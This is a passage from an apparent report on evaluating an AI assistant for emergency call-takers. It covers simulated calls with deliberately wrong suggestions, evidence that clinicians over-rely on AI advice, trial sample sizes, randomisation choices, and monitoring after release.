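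Dispatchers will not follow every suggestion. If they act on half of the useful ones, the assistant has to offer a useful suggestion in about 45% of missed cardiac arrests. Copenhagen's alerts prevented perhaps 8 of 30 misses, and at that rate the assistant would have to offer one in about 83%. A centre should use its own simulation results to choose between these assumptions. It would need about 68,000 calls to collect 100 missed arrests, which would take five months at the rate Copenhagen received calls during its trial.

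Even then, the 45% would be optimistic. If the assistant silently suggests asking whether a man is breathing normally, but the call-taker asks about his medicines instead, the recording cannot show what the caller would have said about his breathing or which suggestions would have followed. Simulated calls can show this, because the call-taker is free to ask the suggested question and the simulated caller can answer it.

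### Simulated calls with wrong suggestions

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports a study that a dispatch centre could adapt. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, with an AI assistant visible in some and hidden in the rest. The doctors listed the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations when they could see the assistant and 62.3% when it was hidden.

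The assistant kept producing suggestions even when hidden from doctors, so the researchers could also count how often doctors made the same mistakes on their own. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis in 55.8% of cases if they could see it and 38.8% if they could not. The 17-point difference could be due to chance. The study lists Medsys AI, which makes the assistant, among its affiliations.

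A dispatch centre should deliberately add errors to the assistant's suggestions, since a good assistant may make too few to study. The errors should come after a run of correct suggestions, when staff have begun to trust the assistant. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists saw ten correct suggestions about mammograms, then 40 more, of which 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% when the suggestion was correct to 19.8% when it was wrong, and very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. A real assistant should be wrong much less often than the one in the experiment, which could make staff even less watchful.

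If 60 call-takers each handled 20 simulated calls, and the assistant made a wrong suggestion in three of the 20, the centre would observe 180 responses to wrong suggestions. Another 60 call-takers should handle the same calls without the assistant. The difference between the groups would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, so the centre could detect a large problem but not a small one. Language models could play the callers, as they did for Li and colleagues, but the centre should also use actors who cry, interrupt and misunderstand.

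The centre should measure how often call-takers abandon a correct judgement for a wrong suggestion as a share of wrong suggestions, not of all suggestions. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts gave up a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, but those 560 include many in which the advice was right or agreed with the expert. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 3% of all decisions, but in 35% of those where they had been right and the AI wrong. Time pressure did not make the pathology experts give up correct judgements more often, but it did make their errors larger. The centre should therefore run some simulated calls with a queue building up on the screen.

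The layout can affect the result too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people corrected AI suggestions less often when doing so took extra effort. Dismissing a suggestion should therefore take no more effort than accepting it.

Suppose the assistant prevents an error in 5 of every 100 calls where its suggestion is right and causes an error in 40 of every 100 where it is wrong. It would then cause more errors than it prevents if more than about 11% of its suggestions were wrong.

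### How many calls the trial needs

The researchers should assign every call to one trial group or the other before the assistant produces any output. Dispatchers' baseline rate of recognizing cardiac arrest would then be 77.5%, rather than the 90.5% that left little room for improvement in the Copenhagen trial.

The standard formula for the number of arrests in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

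where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the recognition rates without and with the assistant. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of the expected size. With rates of 77.5% and 82.5%, the result is 7.84 × 0.31875 / 0.0025, or about 1,000 arrests per group. Only 0.66% of Copenhagen's calls concerned an arrest, so 2,000 arrests would take roughly 300,000 calls.

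Exclusions could raise the number of calls needed. In Copenhagen, they reduced about 944 flagged arrests to 654. With similar losses, the trial would need about 440,000 calls.

No realistic trial could also detect an effect on survival. In the Korean registry, about 3 more patients in every 100 recovered with good brain function when a bystander gave CPR. If recognising an arrest helped patients that much, raising recognition by five percentage points would improve overall survival by 0.15 percentage points, and a trial would need hundreds of thousands of arrests to detect that. Agweyu and colleagues had the same problem in Kenya, estimating that they would need over 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in rare events such as death.

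The Kenyan research also shows why recognition is an imperfect substitute for patient outcomes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), an earlier study of 39,849 visits to the same clinics, linked an almost identical assistant to fewer errors in diagnosis and treatment. But in the randomised trial, treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with the assistant and 2.0% without it, and the difference was not significant after adjustment. A dispatch trial should therefore also record how soon compressions start, how many people receive them needlessly, and how long other callers wait.

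In the first phase of the trial, a supervisor should listen to every call that uses the assistant. An independent safety board with the power to stop the trial could review the results after 3,000 such calls. The Kenyan study's board held its first review after 1,000 patients, and researchers had to report any serious event to it within 48 hours.

### Randomising calls or call-takers

Randomising each call separately, as in Copenhagen, largely cancels out differences in call-takers' skill. But call-takers also use what they learn from the assistant on calls without it, so the trial understates the benefit. To avoid this, Agweyu and colleagues randomised clinicians instead of patients.

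Randomising call-takers reduces this problem but requires more arrests, because calls handled by the same person tend to turn out alike. The number needed is multiplied by the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of arrests per call-taker and *ρ* measures how similar their results are. The Kenyan researchers assumed a design effect of 1.5 with about 90 patients per clinician, which implies a *ρ* of about 0.0056. With the same *ρ*, the design effect would be 1.55 if 20 call-takers handled 100 arrests each and 1.11 if 100 call-takers handled 20 each. In the second case, the trial would need about 335,000 calls before exclusions.

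For this assistant, randomising at least 100 call-takers across several centres seems the better choice, because call-takers can easily learn and reuse suggested questions, probably more easily than an alert that only names a condition. The phone system would have to distribute calls automatically, as in the Danish video trial.

Some mixing between the groups would remain. In Kenya, 306 patients saw clinicians from both groups, and a configuration error briefly gave some clinicians in the comparison group access to the assistant. A dispatch trial would have the same problem when a call-taker in one group passes a call to someone in the other. The researchers should count such calls in the group of the call-taker who answered first.

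The assistant should stay the same during the trial, but the protocol may have to change. NHS Pathways changes about every 12 weeks, so a two-year trial would span eight or nine versions. The researchers could update the approved text for both groups on the same day and leave the language model unchanged. They could also run newer models silently alongside it, so that a good result would not apply only to a model that is no longer sold.

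### Monitoring after release

The limited release should begin with a few trained call-takers on shifts with a supervisor present. There is little research to guide the monitoring. The review *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found limited direct evidence of how health organisations monitor, adapt and retire their models.

The centre can monitor the assistant with the same logs of suggestions and responses that it would need in a lawsuit. These should include what the call-taker said next, because a click on "accept" does not prove that the call-taker asked the question. The override rate is hard to interpret alone. In Kenya, experts rated 91.8% of the reviewed advice as definitely or mostly safe, but clinicians fully followed only 19.5% of it. The experts thought the clinicians' decisions about following the advice were justified in only 28.4% of cases. Reviewers should therefore count the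 good suggestions that call-takers rejected separately from the bad ones they accepted.

**Hospital outcomes.** Copenhagen could match calls to its cardiac arrest registry by personal identification number. A centre without such a number would have to match them by time, address and ambulance record. The matching should include calls in which the assistant produced no output and calls that led to no ambulance, because these are the most likely to contain missed emergencies.

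**Call reviews.** The centre needs a random sample of calls to estimate the error rate and a targeted sample to find more errors, and it should never pool the two. The American minimum of 2% would mean 2,600 random reviews a year at a centre with 130,000 calls. If those reviews found no harmful instructions, the 95% upper bound on the rate would still be about 1 in 870 calls, or 150 calls a year. The targeted sample should include unrecognised cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths, repeat calls within a day and suggestions that call-takers rejected in life-threatening cases.

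**Language groups.** If 2% of those 130,000 callers speak a particular language, they will report about 17 cardiac arrests a year, too few to detect anything but a very large difference. The centre would also need bilingual reviewers and regular test calls. The American 911 centre that Court and colleagues visited serves a city of 900,000 people and had no ongoing evaluation of its translation service. Centres should also repeat paired tests, like those of Guey and colleagues, in each language.

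**Version control.** The centre should log the version of every component in use, including the speech recogniser, and its contract should forbid the supplier from changing anything without notice. After each change, the centre should rerun the recorded calls and restart the count of clean calls. *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions*, a review of 65 randomised trials of medical AI, found that the algorithm version was among the items most consistently missing from the trial reports.

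**Incidents and drills.** Staff should be able to report a bad suggestion with one click and without fear of punishment, and a doctor should review serious reports the same day. The centre should also switch the assistant off for randomly chosen shifts, including busy ones, because London's untested backup failed when staff needed it. These shifts would keep call-takers in practice and give the centre a continuing comparison group for detecting drift.

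### The cost of waiting

These stages would take one centre of Copenhagen's size about three years. A short-staffed centre could reasonably object that people will die while it waits for a useful tool. With about 1,100 arrests a year, a five-point gain in recognition would mean 56 more recognised annually. If 3 in 100 of those patients made a good recovery because of it, a three-year delay would mean about five fewer good recoveries. The loss would be smaller in practice because half the call-takers would use the assistant during the trial, but larger if it also helped with strokes or choking.

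The objection holds only if the assistant works. If the assistant made call-takers overlook 1 in 15 of the arrests they now recognise, those misses would cancel the whole gain, and the centre might not notice without a trial.

Short staffing also makes call length more important to measure. In the Spanish simulation, consultations took 10.7% longer with the assistant. Suppose ten call-takers are busy 85% of the time with calls averaging three minutes. A standard queueing formula, which assumes that calls arrive at random and nobody hangs up, gives an average wait of about one minute. Making calls 10.7% longer would raise the average wait to about four and a half minutes, while making them 10% shorter would reduce it to about 23 seconds. An assistant could therefore help or harm callers more by changing how long they wait than through its suggestions.

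Centres can shorten the delay by working together. Five centres of Copenhagen's size could finish the trial in about five months and could share recordings and simulated calls. A centre that can train only a few call-takers at a time could also draw lots for who starts first. Some would have to wait anyway, and the lottery would allow a fair comparison.

Other uses could start sooner. Training simulators like the one Chen and Ma describe put no caller at risk, and software can mark finished calls for coaching if a person checks the marks before they affect anyone's job. Live transcription could start after the recorded-call stage, provided that call-takers still ask callers to repeat the address. Machine translation might be justified earlier for callers who would otherwise wait in silence for an interpreter, but the interpreter should still join the call as soon as possible.

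An agent on the non-emergency line could relieve staff more than any of these. But the centre should measure how often it misses emergencies, first on recorded calls before it answers callers alone, and then on a random sample of live calls.
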